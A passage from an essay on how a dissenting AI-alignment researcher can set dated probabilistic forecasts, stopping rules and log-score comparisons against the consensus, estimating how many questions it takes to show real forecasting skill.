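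Alignment probably resembles the hard version of the problem, since it has few researchers and little data on which approaches work. The field may also have only a few years, which is too little time to learn a hundred times more slowly. A dissenter should therefore read everyone's results but not abandon an approach after one or two discouraging ones.

### Running the project

Persistence needs a limit, or a dissenter could spend ten years on a mistake. The sceptic who wants to recheck 20 published explanations should start by writing down the claim, a date and a probability:

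> By 30 June 2027, I will have tested 20 published explanations on the next version of the model each one describes. At most seven will still hold. I give this a 27% probability.

The sceptic should then name the earliest observation that would count against the claim. Here it could come from the quickest test, which is to check two of the 20 explanations, chosen at random because the sceptic might otherwise pick the ones that look weakest. Suppose about a quarter of explanations hold if the sceptic is right and about three quarters if the sceptic is wrong. If both hold, a result nine times as likely if the sceptic is wrong, the probability that the sceptic is right falls from 27% to 4%. If both fail, it rises to 77%, and if only one holds, it stays at 27%. A few days' work can therefore settle most of a question that would otherwise take months.

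A longer project needs a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for giving up. Suppose the project with a 24% chance of success takes a year of work and would be worth ten years of work if it succeeded. If the idea is right, there is a 70% chance of an encouraging early result within six months, and if it is wrong there will be none. If six months pass without one, the chance of success falls to (0.24 × 0.3) / (0.24 × 0.3 + 0.76) = 8.7%.

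The remaining six months have an expected value of 0.087 × 10, or about 0.87 years of work, and take half a year. If the researcher has nothing better to do, it makes sense to continue, even though the project has become much less promising. But if another project is worth twice the time it takes, six months on it would be worth a full year, so the researcher should switch. The rule could be to stop at six months if the chance of success is below 10%. Setting the rule at the start matters because someone who has spent six months on an idea can easily find a reason to spend six more.

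Researchers should also publish their forecasts, or bet on them, before the results arrive. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), the mathematician Niall MacKay describes leading a football forecasting contest with a few matches left and switching to more cautious forecasts to protect the lead. These were almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the person in second place had been copying all along. MacKay concludes that everyone should submit all their forecasts in advance.

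Every six months or so, the researcher should review the list with someone who holds the consensus view. That person can judge which claims came true. They can then compare scores and check whether the project has met its stopping rule. The 20-experiment test could provide the first scores, but showing a real edge usually takes longer.

### How long proof of skill takes

Suppose a researcher gives 40% to each of a series of events, the consensus gives 20%, and the true rate is 40%. Each time an event happens, the researcher's logarithmic score beats the consensus by ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.693. Each time one doesn't, the researcher falls behind by 0.288. The average gain per question is

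0.4 × 0.693 − 0.6 × 0.288 = 0.105

in units called nats. Evidence that favours the researcher's forecasts over the consensus by 20 to 1 requires a lead of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. At 0.105 nats a question, that takes about 29 independent questions.

The same figure also measures how fast someone could make money by betting at the consensus's odds, where a winning bet earns a profit of four times the stake. Someone who knows that the true chance is 40% does best in the long run by staking a quarter of their money each time, so that a win doubles their money and a loss leaves three quarters of it. The logarithm of their money then rises by an average of 0.105 per bet, so their money typically grows by about 11% each time. MacKay explains this link and warns that the gain shrinks quickly for people who overestimate their edge.

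| Researcher | Consensus | True rate | Gain per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 0.311 nats | 10 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.105 nats | 29 |
| 40% | 30% | 40% | 0.023 nats | 133 |
| 40% | 20% | 30% | 0.007 nats | 456 |

The last row is the most discouraging. The researcher's forecasts there are as far above the true rate as the consensus is below it, so the researcher has almost no measurable advantage despite being right that the consensus was too low.

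These are averages, so luck can still hide a real edge. After 29 questions, the researcher in the second row has only about a 51% chance of having reached 20-to-1 evidence, and a 12% chance of being behind the consensus. Reaching 20-to-1 with 90% probability would take about 80 questions. If only one dissenter in 20 has such an edge and the rest are no better than the consensus, even 20-to-1 evidence raises the probability that a dissenter has the edge from 5% to only about 51%.

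Simulations and experience suggest similar numbers. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by a Metaculus employee, simulates contests between a perfect forecaster and one who is wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster still wins about 24% of contests with 50 questions. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project writes in *The forecasting proficiency test* that it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck. The article also suggests a faster method, which scores people by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's. That method is useless for a dissenter because it counts every disagreement with the crowd as a mistake.

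Keeping score on AI questions usually takes even longer because the answers are correlated. One unexpectedly strong model can settle ten benchmark questions at once. If the correlation between any two answers is 0.02, the researcher needs about 68 questions to get as much evidence as from 29 independent ones. If it is 0.1, no number of questions is enough, because even thousands provide only about as much evidence as ten independent ones. Researchers should therefore choose questions from different subjects and years. Someone who finds ten independent disagreements a year would need about three years to reach 29.

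### How scorekeeping goes wrong

Dissenters can keep a record of their forecasts for years and learn nothing from it if they make claims that never resolve, such as "this line of research will not lead anywhere". A sign of this problem is that most of the old forecasts still have no answer. Before adding a claim, the researcher can ask two people on opposite sides of the disagreement what would settle it. If their answers differ, the claim needs rewording.

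Changed criteria are harder to notice, because each change can seem reasonable. Suppose the sceptic finds that 12 of the 20 explanations still hold, then decides that an explanation should count only if it covers every case. That reduces the number to six and makes the original claim true. The stricter standard may well be better, but the sceptic chose it after seeing the results. Comparing the current wording with the dated original exposes the change. The sceptic should record a miss under the original wording and make a new forecast under the stricter one.

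A researcher who counts only hits ends up with too few misses for the probabilities they gave. Someone who usually says 30% but remembers three hits and one miss has probably forgotten several misses. The list of forecasts should therefore include those the researcher never mentioned in public.

Researchers who discuss their ideas only with people who agree tend to learn of the main objections after publication. They can check for this by counting how many of a draft's readers had disagreed with them before. They can also write down the three objections they expect from critics, then ask a critic for three. If none match, the researchers don't yet understand the view they are rejecting.
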